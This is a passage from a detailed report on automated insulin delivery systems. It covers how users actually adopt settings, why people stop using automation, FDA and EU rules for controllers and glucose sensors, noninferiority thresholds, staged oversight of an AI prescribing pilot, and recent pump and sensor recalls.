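
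| | All users | Recommended settings |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 72.3% | 78.8% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 25.6% | 19.0% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 2.2% |

MiniMed's *What's driving your Time in Range?* reports a newer count, in which 8,558 of 20,245 users (42%) used the recommended settings between October 2023 and April 2026. Use may have grown, but the two counts cover different groups and may define use differently. In *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*, Bassi, Spacco and colleagues (2025) still describe adoption in routine practice as limited.

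Selection could explain why the table shows almost no extra lows at the aggressive settings. Suppose 100 people start with a target of 100 mg/dL. Eighty spend 1.5% of their time below 70 mg/dL, and the other 20 spend 6% there and switch to a higher target. The average time below 70 among people using the lower target then falls from 2.4% to 1.5%. MiniMed included only users with at least 10 days of sensor data, which leaves out anyone who gave up sooner, and it cautions against extrapolating the results to new patients.

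An earlier dataset shows a clearer trade-off in children under 15. Bassi and colleagues report that, with a two-hour active insulin time, those with a target of 100 mg/dL spent 78.9% of their time in range and 3.6% below 70 mg/dL. With a target of 110, the figures were 76.5% and 2.7%. The children with the lower target spent about 35 more minutes a day in range, but also about 13 more minutes low. If all the differences were in mild highs and lows, the lower target would score only about half a point better on the Glycemia Risk Index. A family worried about lows at night could reasonably choose 110.

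Random assignment removes much of the selection problem. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* summarizes the 780G's main trial, in which 157 adolescents and adults used targets of 100 and 120 mg/dL for 45 days each, in random order. Time in range was higher with the 100 mg/dL target. This result supports the direction of the difference in the pump data, but not its size.

### Leaving automated mode

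Users can also reject a controller by turning it off. The MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid system, adjusted background insulin in its "Auto Mode" but required finger-prick readings to calibrate the sensor. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode after three months, and 33% after a year.

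Of the 26 people who had stopped by then, 16 blamed sensor problems, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections, and two stopped because of sports. Most therefore stopped because of the work and the equipment, and few because of the glucose target. Those who continued did so mainly to spend more time in range.

*Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation* (2020) found a similar rate of stopping among 92 young people, 28 of whom stopped within six months. Those who stopped rated calibration, the number of alarms and the time needed to make the system work as the worst problems. Some were also disappointed with their glucose control. People with higher HbA1c at the start, who had more to gain from the system, were more likely to stop, with odds 2.7 times higher for each additional percentage point.

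Rates of use varied between clinics. The Endocrine Society (2019) reports that nearly a fifth of first-time 670G users in a Boston study stopped. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* describes a diverse group of adults in which 31% never started the automated mode. Later systems removed some of the reasons people stopped or never started, and *Closed-loop systems* describes the 780G as much easier to use.

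When patients stop using a controller, its average benefit across a clinic falls. If automation adds 9 percentage points of time in range but a third of patients turn it off, the average gain is 6 points. A controller with a less ambitious goal that added 7 points and kept 95% of its users would do slightly better, with an average gain of 6.65 points. An engineer who compared the two only while they were running would wrongly favor the first.

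### Systems whose users write the goal

Open-source systems let users change the algorithm as well as its settings. The first versions relied on carbohydrate entries and manual meal doses, like early commercial systems. According to *Fully closed-loop systems*, users soon asked for better control after meals. In response, developers of the OpenAPS algorithm added "supermicroboluses", small extra doses paired with a cut in background insulin, so that more of the insulin acts early. They also let the algorithm respond faster when glucose rises without a carbohydrate entry. A later addition adjusts the estimate of insulin sensitivity using the total daily dose and recent sensor readings.

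These changes addressed some of the frustrations that lead people to enter fake carbs or skip meal announcements. Users with access to the code could make the system respond to an unannounced meal, instead of entering fake carbs to get more insulin. They also had a wider choice of targets. The twiist pump, which runs the Loop algorithm, accepts a correction range between 87 and 180 mg/dL, while the 780G offers three fixed values. For pregnant women who use open-source systems, the Italian statement suggests a fasting target of 85–90 mg/dL, which they can enter directly.

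The safety evidence is encouraging but limited. The Italian statement describes eight pregnancies managed with Loop, in which time in range averaged 78% in the third trimester and, as in the CREATE trial, no severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis occurred. But eight pregnancies amount to about six person-years, so the true rate of severe hypoglycemia could be as high as 50 per 100 person-years.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed a larger group. Of 558 participants, 77 (14%) stopped sending data within six months. Fifteen of them confirmed that they had stopped using Loop, but what happened to the other 62 is unknown. Even if all 77 had quit, the rate would be less than half the rate at which people quit the 670G in the study by Lal and colleagues. The comparison is biased in Loop's favor because people who build their own system are unusually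 motivated and skilled. For the same reason, the Loop results can't show that every patient would be safe with unrestricted settings.

### Wrong goals and risky workarounds

Pregnancy provides the best evidence that a workaround can show that a system's goal is wrong. Pregnant women and their doctors want lower glucose than the pump's lowest target, and the guidelines recommend it. In the interviews about the menstrual cycle, the target was acceptable but the system's estimate of insulin sensitivity was not. Offering lower targets would help pregnant women, but the women in the interviews would still have to make the same weekly adjustments.

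Other workarounds probably defeat limits that users need. If Atik-Altinok and colleagues are right that young people were making up for forgotten meal entries, a different target would not have solved the problem. Late entries are risky because the controller may already have increased insulin in response to high glucose, and the new dose adds to that insulin. Users may also underestimate the value of a limit because they see the high glucose that follows a reduced meal dose, but not the low that a full dose might have caused.

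Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking users to mark false entries and comparing glucose over the next few hours with similar periods without them. If lows were rare and glucose settled near the user's goal, the controller was probably too cautious for that person. Frequent lows would suggest the limit was justified. A mode such as Boost could provide the same information without a special study, because the pump would record each request for more insulin separately from food.

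## Regulators' records: which measures count as proof

Patients and doctors can choose only among the settings that a regulator has allowed a manufacturer to offer. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its rules and clearance files show what it accepted as evidence that a controller works well enough.

### The US rule for insulin controllers

A new type of medical device in the United States automatically falls into class III, which has the strictest review. In July 2019, Tandem asked the FDA to place Control-IQ in class II instead, and the agency agreed that December. It also set requirements for later controllers of the same type, which *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (FDA, 2022) added to the federal regulations as section 862.1356. A manufacturer that meets these requirements can use the 510(k) process by showing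 that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

The rule gives the purpose of these devices as "maintaining glycemic control", but it sets no glucose target, minimum time in range or maximum time below range. Manufacturers must supply clinical data showing performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", a phrase that appears ten times in the rule.

The requirements for the equipment are more specific. A human-factors study must show that the intended users can operate the controller safely. Treatment must stay safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact returns. The manufacturer must test what happens if, for example, the tubing blocks while the devices are disconnected.

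The controller must also log its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. It is not required to log the target in use or the carbohydrates the user entered. A minimal log could therefore show that the pump gave three units at 8 p.m., but not whether a false carbohydrate entry caused the dose.

The FDA lists 12 risks that the requirements are meant to control, including hidden software flaws, insecure data and users' mistakes. A badly chosen goal would come under "inappropriate drug delivery" because it has no item of its own. The agency addresses that risk through clinical data, software tests, training and labeling. A controller that reliably held everyone at 170 mg/dL could pass all the technical tests, so only the FDA's judgment of the clinical data would keep it off the market.

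For Control-IQ, that data came from the randomized trial of 168 people described earlier. According to the decision memorandum that Innolitics republishes, the FDA also ordered a post-market study to confirm the system's safety in ordinary use. The rule lets the agency ask for such studies of later controllers when it wants to look for rare harms.

The FDA's advice on other closed-loop devices has a similar emphasis. Its 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, covers topics such as sensor faults, fallback modes and keeping users aware of what the controller is doing. It does not specify which oxygen saturation or depth of anesthesia is best for a patient.

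### Numerical limits for sensors

The FDA was much more exact about the sensors that supply these controllers. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets out section 862.1355, which requires manufacturers to compare sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood glucose. In adults, the results must meet these limits:

| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Distance from blood glucose | Share of readings that must be this close |
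|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Within 15 mg/dL | More than 85% |
| Below 70 | Within 40 mg/dL | More than 98% |
| 70–180 | Within 15% | More than 70% |
| 70–180 | Within 40% | More than 99% |
| Above 180 | Within 15% | More than 80% |
| Above 180 | Within 40% | More than 99% |
| Any | Within 20% | More than 87% |

The lower 95% confidence limit has to exceed each required percentage, so a small study needs a higher percentage of close readings than a large one. To meet the 85% requirement, a study would need about 90 of 100 independent readings to be close enough, or about 870 of 1,000.

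Two further limits concern the most dangerous errors. No sensor reading may be above 180 when blood glucose is below 70, or below 70 when blood glucose is above 180. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose clearly rising while it is actually falling fast, and the same limit applies in the other direction. A false rise could lead a controller to add insulin just before a low.

Regulators can set a numerical standard more easily for a sensor than for a controller, because a laboratory can measure what the sensor should have read. There is no such reference for a controller's time in range, which also depends on who uses it, what they eat and how often they announce meals. If the FDA had required 70% time in range, the iLet would have failed with 65% in its main trial, although it added 11 percentage points. A company could also have met the requirement by enrolling people who already had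 good control.

That is a good argument against a fixed minimum for time in range, but a weaker one against a maximum for serious lows. The 2019 consensus panel had already set a limit of 1% of time below 54 mg/dL for most adults. The FDA could have adopted that limit and set looser or stricter ones for particular groups. Because the rule sets no numerical limit, the agency can judge each device individually, but outsiders can't tell from the rule what would count as too many lows.

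### The threshold for the MiniMed 780G

In practice, manufacturers set the missing numbers in their study protocols. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*, Nally, Sherr and colleagues (2026) tested the 780G with a new disposable sensor in children and adults with type 1 diabetes. The study had no control group. After a run-in of about two weeks, everyone used the full algorithm for three months. The researchers compared results from the last six to seven weeks with a threshold taken from trials of the older MiniMed 670G.

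The main test was for noninferiority, which means showing that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a chosen margin. Here the margin was 7.5 percentage points of time in range, or 108 minutes a day. A second noninferiority test allowed time below 54 mg/dL to be up to 2 percentage points higher than with the 670G.

| | Ages 7–17 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range with the 670G | 65.3% | 73.7% |
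| Threshold for the 780G | 57.8% | 66.2% |
| Result during the run-in | 54.4% | 66.5% |
| Result with the full algorithm | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| Threshold for time below 54 | 2.71% | 2.86% |
| Result for time below 54 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The system passed easily, but the test was not very demanding. The adults' average was already slightly above the threshold during the run-in, before automatic corrections were available. That average would still have failed the formal test, because the lower bound of its confidence interval was 64.1%. Given the number of adults and the spread of their results, an average of about 68% would have been enough to pass.

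The margin for lows is harder to defend. It would have allowed about 40 minutes a day below 54 mg/dL, more than three times the 670G's figure and nearly three times the consensus limit. Participants in the younger group actually spent about six minutes a day below that level, and adults about three, so Medtronic could have met a much stricter limit.

The run-in also makes the 780G's improvement look larger than it probably was. According to the FDA's clearance file (2025), 86% of the younger participants and 75% of the adults were already using a closed-loop system when they enrolled. During the run-in, only those who came from a Medtronic pump with automation could keep using automation, and only for background insulin. Some of the others therefore had less automation than usual when the researchers measured their baseline.

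HbA1c offers a fairer comparison because the researchers measured it before the run-in. It fell from 7.7% to 7.3% in the younger group and from 7.4% to 6.7% in adults. That suggests a benefit over people's usual treatment, though frequent visits to the study clinic may explain part of the drop.

The study recorded two severe lows and one case of ketoacidosis, all in adults, and attributed none to the device. One low followed a dose that the user started. The other followed three manual injections by a man who had disconnected his pump and had not checked his glucose. The person with ketoacidosis had gone about 12 hours without replacing an expired sensor. The algorithm probably did not cause these events directly. But a system that depends on people replacing sensors should also be judged on what happens when they don't, and the study was too small to measure that. It also excluded anyone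 who had had ketoacidosis or repeated serious lows in the previous six months.

The same clearance covered a simpler feature that suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose. In one of the supporting studies, researchers tried to lower the glucose of 71 people and succeeded in 69. With the feature on, 27 of them still had a hypoglycemic event. The study still met its success criteria, which concerned device-related serious events, ketoacidosis and unexpected harms, but did not require the feature to prevent any particular share of lows.

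### How standards could slip

Noninferiority tests can let standards fall if each new product is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before. If three successive pumps each lost the full 7.5 points allowed, time in range for adults would fall from the 670G's 73.7% to 66.2%, then 58.7%, then 51.2%. Users of the third pump would spend over five hours less in range each day than users of the 670G, even though each pump had been found noninferior to the one before it.

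The decline would usually be slower, because a company has to show with statistical confidence that its product is within the margin. But in a study like the one in adults, a system that was truly 6 points worse would still pass about half the time, and three such steps would lower the result by 18 points.

Medtronic's protocol provided some protection against slipping standards by keeping the 670G as the reference and including a secondary test of whether the 780G was better outright. The lower confidence limits for time in range were 69.5% in the younger group and 78.7% in adults, well above the 670G's results, so standards clearly did not slip in this case.

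But keeping an old reference could let a worse pump pass. If Medtronic used the same threshold for its next pump, a result of 68% in adults could pass even though users of the present pump reached 80.2%, a loss of almost three hours a day. A threshold therefore has to rise as products improve, but should not fall when a weaker product reaches the market.

The 510(k) process offers some protection because the FDA compares a new device with one already on sale and can reject a threshold it considers too low. Competition also helps, since doctors can recommend a different pump. Neither is as reliable as a randomized comparison with a good current system. Such trials cost more and take longer. They may be unnecessary for a new sensor or a minor software change but would be worthwhile for a new dosing algorithm.

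### Equivalent devices with different goals

In August 2025, the FDA cleared the 780G's SmartGuard algorithm as substantially equivalent to Control-IQ. The two systems have noticeably different settings:

| | Control-IQ | SmartGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Normal target | 112.5–160 mg/dL | 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL |
| Active insulin time | Fixed at 5 hours | 2 to 8 hours, set by the user |
| Goal of automatic corrections | 110 mg/dL | 120 mg/dL |
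| How often it can give corrections | Once an hour | Every 5 minutes |

In the clearance file, Medtronic describes the technological differences as "minor" and concludes that they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA accepted that the devices were equivalent, which legally means that they have the same intended use and that the new one is as safe and effective as the old one. The two devices could still give the same patient different doses, and they may never have been compared directly in a trial.

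If equivalence required the same target, every manufacturer would have to copy Tandem's, and pregnant women would have even fewer suitable pumps. But because targets can differ, a patient learns almost nothing from the word "equivalent" about how a pump balances high glucose against low glucose.

A device found equivalent can then become the reference for the next one. A February 2026 clearance, republished by Innolitics, shows that Medtronic compared a later version of SmartGuard with the August 2025 version rather than with Control-IQ. The algorithm had not changed, and the FDA had already reviewed all the clinical evidence. The new version could also be used for type 2 diabetes and with two faster insulins, but Medtronic had obtained separate clearances for those uses.

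### Simulated patients in regulatory files

In 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator in place of animal tests for insulin controllers. Researchers could then support a request to begin human studies with results from virtual patients instead of months of animal experiments. Good simulated results can justify a carefully supervised trial even if they would be too weak to justify selling the controller.

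Medtronic later used its own simulator to provide part of the evidence for clearance. The clinical study had tested only one sensor, so the company simulated the 780G with another and concluded that the results should be clinically equivalent. It followed FDA guidance from November 2023 on judging whether a computer model is credible for a particular purpose. To check the model, it compared virtual patients with real ones from its clinical studies, using criteria fixed in advance.

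The simulations also compared combinations of target and active insulin time over 88 days:

| Setting | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Target 100, active insulin time 2 hours | 81.8% | 2.3% |
| Target 120, active insulin time 4 hours | 76.0% | 1.0% |

The more aggressive setting, which the manufacturer recommends, added 84 minutes a day in range and 19 minutes below 70. Average time below 70 stayed within the 4% guideline at every setting. However, the file lists only some settings as keeping time below 54 under 1% in every age group, and the recommended setting is not among them. Those listed are all three targets with a four-hour active insulin time, and the targets of 110 and 120 with a three-hour time.

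Results from real users are more reassuring. In the study by Nally and colleagues, people who used the recommended settings spent no more than about 2% of their time below 70. But their doctors had chosen those settings, so people prone to lows may have received safer ones. The FDA cleared the whole range of settings and left the choice among them to doctors and patients.

A simulator that matches real patients on average time in range may still fail to predict rare emergencies. The learned controllers described earlier had good averages but occasionally killed a virtual patient. A simulator is better suited to comparing sensors or targets than to estimating how many users will have a severe low.

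### Stricter endpoints for diabetes drugs

The FDA reviews drugs and devices in separate centers, and its drug reviewers take a stricter view of glucose measures. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2023), a draft guidance on drug trials, treats a lower HbA1c as a validated surrogate for a lower risk of small-vessel disease, based on long-term trials such as the DCCT. A company can therefore win approval for a drug by showing that it lowers HbA1c, without a later trial to confirm that fewer people lose their sight.

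The guidance also proposes hypoglycemia as a main endpoint, which companies had rarely used before. Severe hypoglycemia counts as a clinical outcome because it directly affects how a person functions or survives. Glucose below 54 mg/dL is acceptable as a surrogate for harms such as confusion and poor coordination. The FDA prefers trials to count severe events, but accepts combining them with glucose below 54 mg/dL when severe events are expected to be very rare.

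The FDA considers time in range a biomarker that is not an established surrogate for a clinical outcome, and does not accept it as the primary endpoint for a claim of better glucose control. Once a drug has succeeded on HbA1c or hypoglycemia, its label may include time-in-range results as supporting information.

The 780G study almost reversed this arrangement. Time in range was its primary measure of effectiveness, and the change in HbA1c was its primary measure of *safety*. There is a reasonable case for treating a controller differently from a new drug, because a controller delivers insulin, whose benefits and risks doctors already know, whereas a new drug might lower glucose and harm the heart in some unexpected way. But a controller can reach the same time in range with more or fewer lows, so this argument supports using time in range only together with a strict limit on lows.

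The drug guidance addresses that trade-off by requiring a company that claims its drug causes fewer lows to show that average glucose is about the same as with the comparison treatment. The drug's effect on HbA1c may be at most 0.1 percentage points worse, with an upper confidence limit no more than 0.3 points worse. A difference of 0.1 points is about 3 mg/dL in average glucose. A drug that prevented lows but left HbA1c 0.2 points higher would therefore fail, however large the trial.

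Section 862.1356 has no equivalent rule for controllers. A manufacturer could reduce lows by raising the target from 110 to 130 mg/dL, and the FDA would have to decide whether the higher average was acceptable. The drug rule would be too rigid for someone who has frequent severe lows and would accept a higher average to avoid them. But if manufacturers had to meet it before advertising a better algorithm, it would distinguish real improvement from a change of target.

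### Time in range since 2023

The FDA's *Submitting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data in Clinical Trials*, published in May 2026, contains technical specifications for companies that submit CGM data from drug trials. It specifies the data's format, such as how to record each reading and the reason for any gap. A sensor that reads every five minutes should produce 288 records a day.

Gaps in the readings matter because the missing hours may differ from the rest. If a patient's recorded time in range is 70% but a tenth of the readings are missing, the true figure could be between 63% and 73%. If the sensor tends to fail at night, the missing readings may include many of the lows.

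The specifications make time in range easier to check but do not raise its status as proof. They use it as an example of an endpoint without defining it, and companies must supply and justify their own definitions. They do not cover closed-loop systems. They still call the 2023 guidance a draft, so the FDA had not finalized its position on time in range three years later.

The FDA seems interested in wider use of such data. Its August 2026 workshop presented the CGM specifications as a model for other digital measurements, according to the agenda, the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Statistical Considerations for Digitally-Derived Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2026). Better data standards, such as a common file format, could help researchers test whether time in range predicts health, but they are not evidence that it does.

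Sensors may also give regulators a measure other than glucose to consider. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) authorized the Libre Duo, the first wearable device that continuously monitors both glucose and ketones. Rising ketones can reveal a lack of insulin, such as when an infusion site fails. The controller rule already allows inputs other than glucose, so a future algorithm could respond directly to ketones if its manufacturer showed that the response was safe.

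### The European approach

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, also uses HbA1c as its main measure of whether a diabetes drug controls glucose. The agency does not approve insulin pumps. Independent organizations called notified bodies assess pumps and other medical devices under EU Regulation 2017/745, and a device that passes can carry the CE mark and go on sale.

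The European regulation names closed-loop systems as an example of class III devices, the highest-risk group. In the United States, FDA's *Product Classification* places insulin controllers in class II and does not list them as life-sustaining. Class III brings closer scrutiny of the clinical evidence, but the European regulation sets no minimum time in range or maximum time below range either.

The European system is also less open about how devices are assessed. Manufacturers of class III devices must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, but notified bodies do not normally publish their full assessments, so it is harder to find out why an assessor accepted a particular threshold or whether anyone questioned it.

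### Changing an algorithm after clearance

A US manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Because small software updates are common, the law lets the company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the company will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

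Medtronic's plan for SmartGuard covers adding connections to pumps and sensors and maintaining existing ones. It does not cover lowering the glucose target or rewriting the dosing algorithm. Those changes need a new clearance, as Omnipod 5's lower target did.

A new sensor can still change the controller's goal in practice. If a sensor read 8% too high on average, a controller that held its readings at 100 mg/dL would hold blood glucose at about 93. If the sensor's other errors were small, nearly every reading would be within 15% of the true value, and the sensor could meet the FDA's accuracy limits, which do not separately restrict average error. Medtronic's plan requires each new device to pass integration tests, but the public summary does not give the pass marks. Those tests should include a check for average error.

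SmartGuard also adapts to each user's changing need for insulin without a software update. This doesn't change its goal, because an algorithm that learns that someone needs 20% more insulin still targets the same glucose level. Letting an algorithm learn to accept more lows in exchange for a better average would involve a new medical judgment, and a manufacturer should need new evidence and permission to do it.

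### Utah's staged oversight of AI prescribing

A pilot in Utah relaxes oversight while an AI system is already in use. The system prescribes acne treatments, and physicians review its work less closely as the pilot goes on, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026. To illustrate, suppose a system of this kind can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and physicians' involvement falls in three stages:

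| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every prescription afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The list of permitted drugs is a constraint like an insulin pump's dose cap, and it would probably provide much of the protection for patients. The stages limit how many people an early mistake can affect, but they provide less assurance about rare mistakes. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they found none in the first 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Physicians can catch an unsuitable prescription, but learning whether the patient's skin improves requires follow-up.

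Insulin controllers could not use the same stages. A pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 500 decisions in less than two days, too many for a physician to approve each one. Reviewing an overdose afterwards would also come too late to protect the patient. Controllers therefore need stronger evidence before use, and supervision instead has to loosen as they move from simulations to monitored trials and then to home use.

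The FDA is trying a different form of gradual permission in its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices. *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) reports that selected devices are exempt from some pre-sale requirements while their manufacturers collect real-world data through Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people. The FDA (2026) named Dexcom the first participant in July.

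Real-world data can reveal problems that small trials miss, but only if someone decides beforehand which results would end the exemption. The same applies to staged prescribing. If a system has treated 500 patients, a low error rate and good results for those patients would be a better reason to reduce oversight than the number treated.

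## Recalls and injury reports

Device failures after sale are a source of evidence. US manufacturers must tell the FDA about serious injuries their devices may have caused, and they usually recall a device that proves faulty. In a recall, the manufacturer may remove the device from use or correct it while people keep using it. In a Class I recall, the most serious type, the fault could cause serious injury or death.

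The table sorts recent recalls by what failed, with the latest injury count in each case.

| What failed | Device | Injuries reported | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | Tandem Mobi, 2026 | 1,248 | Removal of some pumps, new instructions for the rest |
| Safety check | Tandem Mobi, 2025 | 4 | Software update |
| Alarm speaker | Tandem t:slim X2, 2025 | 59 | New pump after a failure; software update planned |
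| Sensor | FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus, 2025 | 860, plus 7 deaths | Replacement sensors |
| Pump tubing | Omnipod 5, March 2026 | 476 | Replacement pods |
| Pump tubing | Several Omnipod models, May 2026 | 24 | Replacement pods |
| Power supply | Tandem t:connect phone app, 2024 | 224 | Two app updates, then a reinstallation |

None of these recalls concerned a glucose target or the weight that a controller gives to lows.

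### False blockage alarms in the Tandem Mobi

Tandem's Mobi is a small insulin pump that users operate from a smartphone, according to MedTech Dive. In November 2026, the FDA announced that some of these pumps were sounding false alarms for blocked tubing. Each alarm suspended insulin until the user acknowledged it and restarted delivery. Newsroom America (2026) reports that Tandem had counted 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) lists the recall as Class I.

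A pump can't directly detect whether insulin is entering the body, so it infers a blockage from indirect signs, such as pressure in the tubing. If it keeps pumping against a real blockage, the controller counts the trapped insulin as insulin on board, and that insulin may enter the body all at once when the blockage clears. Stopping prevents both problems without depriving the patient of insulin, since none was getting through. But if the alarm is false, stopping cuts off insulin that was reaching the patient.

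Even a fairly accurate blockage check can produce mostly false alarms, because real blockages are rare. Suppose a pump checks for a blockage every five minutes and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, or about once every 35 days. If real blockages happen once every 100 days, about three in four alarms are false, and a user who has learned this may respond more slowly to the next one.

### Why stopping is not a safe default

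People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so an insulin pump that stops delivering will harm them if the interruption lasts. Many other machines are safest when switched off. For example, if a pump stops giving a sedative, the patient usually wakes up.

A hypothetical user needs one unit of background insulin an hour, and each unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL. Her pump stops at midnight with her glucose at 130 mg/dL, and she sleeps until six. The six missing units would eventually raise her glucose by about 240 mg/dL, to 370. Some of that rise comes after she wakes, because insulin delivered before midnight keeps working for part of the night. By the time she restarts the pump, ketoacidosis may be developing, and the new insulin acts slowly.

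AID systems routinely suspend insulin to prevent lows, and the controller resumes delivery when glucose recovers. If only a person can end a suspension, it continues whatever the glucose level, and the controller could not act even on a sensor reading of 300 mg/dL. Restarting insulin then depends on someone noticing the alarm. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System with Control-IQ+ Technology* requires users to see or hear well enough to recognize alerts, but even a user who meets that requirement may sleep through one.

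Some faults have a better default. When sensor data stop, for example, Omnipod 5 falls back to background insulin, which is close to what a person needs overnight. A suspected blockage is harder to handle because the fault may be in the delivery itself. The pump could sound the alarm but keep trying to deliver the background rate for a while. In the example, half an hour of trying would trap at most half a unit behind a real blockage, and the sudden release of that half unit would lower glucose by 20 mg/dL. That looks like a much smaller risk than a night without insulin, but a manufacturer would have to test it, particularly for a blockage during a large meal dose.

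Tandem had a similar problem a year earlier with its Mobi pump, which has a vibration motor for alerts. The pump's software checks the motor by measuring the current through it. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice of November 2025, some software versions wrongly detected faults in working motors. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the sensor and the phone app, so users could no longer see their glucose readings. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 4, and it corrected the fault with new software.

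Some t:slim X2 pumps, an older Tandem model, had a real fault in the part being checked, the speaker. AdaptHealth's *Urgent medical device Correction Tandem Malfunction 16 speaker t slim X2 Insulin* (2025) describes a wiring problem in certain speakers, which the pump detects when the current falls outside a set range. The pump then stops permanently. The FDA's separate *Insulin Pump Correction* notice lists 59 injuries and no deaths. Tandem told users to switch to a backup method if their pump failed, and promised software that would detect failing speakers earlier and add persistent vibration alerts.

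A pump without a working speaker is dangerous mainly because its user may not find out that insulin has stopped. Stopping insulin in response to the fault causes the interruption the speaker was meant to announce. One argument for stopping it is that a person might otherwise ignore the fault and wear a silent pump for weeks. But the pump could prompt the user to replace it without cutting off insulin immediately.

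### A false sensor reading in the loop

In November 2025, Abbott told customers that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were reading too low. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that the problem arose in manufacturing and affected about three million sensors distributed in the United States. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice. The remedy was to look up the sensor's serial number, throw away any affected sensor and request a free replacement.

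The FDA warns that people may respond to a false low reading by eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. The notice does not give the number of injured people who used automated dosing. These sensors can also send readings to connected devices, and a controller acting on false low readings would wrongly withhold insulin every few minutes.

Suppose a sensor reads 100 mg/dL too low. The controller aims for 100, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. With no insulin on board, this happens:

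| | Blood glucose | Sensor reading | Controller's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 180 | 80 | Withholds half a unit of background insulin |
| After the cut takes effect | 200 | 100 | Returns to the background rate |
| From then on | 200 | 100 | Keeps glucose where it is |

According to its records, the controller has now met its goal exactly, with 100% time in range and an average glucose that corresponds to an HbA1c of about 5%, but the patient's real average corresponds to about 8.6%.

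Changing the objective function would not help, because every version of it uses the same reading. A heavier penalty on lows would make matters worse, since the controller would do more to avoid lows that don't exist. The constraints would also make matters worse, because a rule that suspends insulin at 70 mg/dL would now suspend it when glucose is actually 170. The low-glucose alarm would sound too, and if the patient responded by taking 15 grams of carbohydrate, glucose could rise by another 60 mg/dL.

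A controller can sometimes catch a bad sensor by comparing its forecasts with later readings. This works when the readings jump about or drift quickly, but not when the error is constant, because a 40 mg/dL rise in blood glucose still raises the reading by 40 mg/dL, as the controller predicted. Only a separate measurement reveals a constant error, so the FDA tells users to check with a blood glucose meter when readings don't match their symptoms. However, many people feel nothing unusual at 200 mg/dL, and users can't check while they are asleep.

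A sensor that reads too high causes the opposite error. In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) built a test rig that combined a simulated patient, a commercial sensor and the OpenAPS algorithm. Small pumps mixed glucose solution to match the simulated patient's level, the sensor measured the mixture, and the algorithm's doses went back into the simulation. The researchers then used a phone app to replace the sensor's readings with higher ones. The average error rose from 3.6% to 18.8%, and the algorithm gave more insulin. This was a deliberate attack, repeated only three times, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show that a false reading can pass through real hardware and wireless links and affect a dose.

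A controller can also misinterpret correct readings. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect in Control-IQ+ that appeared after a gap in sensor data. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap, the software filled in the missing trend incorrectly and could give too much or too little insulin. Only 85 pumps had the faulty version. Tandem phoned the users and told them to turn off the automation, which left the pumps delivering the programmed background rate.

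### Insulin that never reaches the body

Omnipod pumps are disposable pods that stick to the skin and deliver insulin through a short, soft tube. In March 2026, their manufacturer, Insulet, recalled Omnipod 5 pods whose tube might have a small tear inside the pod. Such a tear lets some of the insulin leak into the casing. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice of April 2026 reports 476 serious injuries and no deaths as of April 17. Insulet told users to stop using affected pods, return any unused ones and request replacements.

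Unlike a bad sensor, an insulin leak leaves the glucose readings accurate but makes the controller overestimate the insulin on board. Suppose the reading is 260 mg/dL and the controller calculates that four units are on board. It forecasts a fall of 160 to a target of 100 and gives no correction. If half the insulin leaked out, glucose falls only to 180. The controller gives more insulin as the readings stay high, and half of that leaks too.

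Some pods stopped and sounded an alarm because leaked insulin had shorted the electronics. For other pods, the best chance of a warning was the alert Omnipod 5 gives when it reaches its cap on automatic insulin delivery while glucose stays high. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) stresses that this alert responds to persistent high glucose and does not detect leaks. A partial leak might never trigger it. The cap was meant to prevent overdosing, but it also gave some protection against underdosing because its designers had chosen to tell the user when the controller could do no more.

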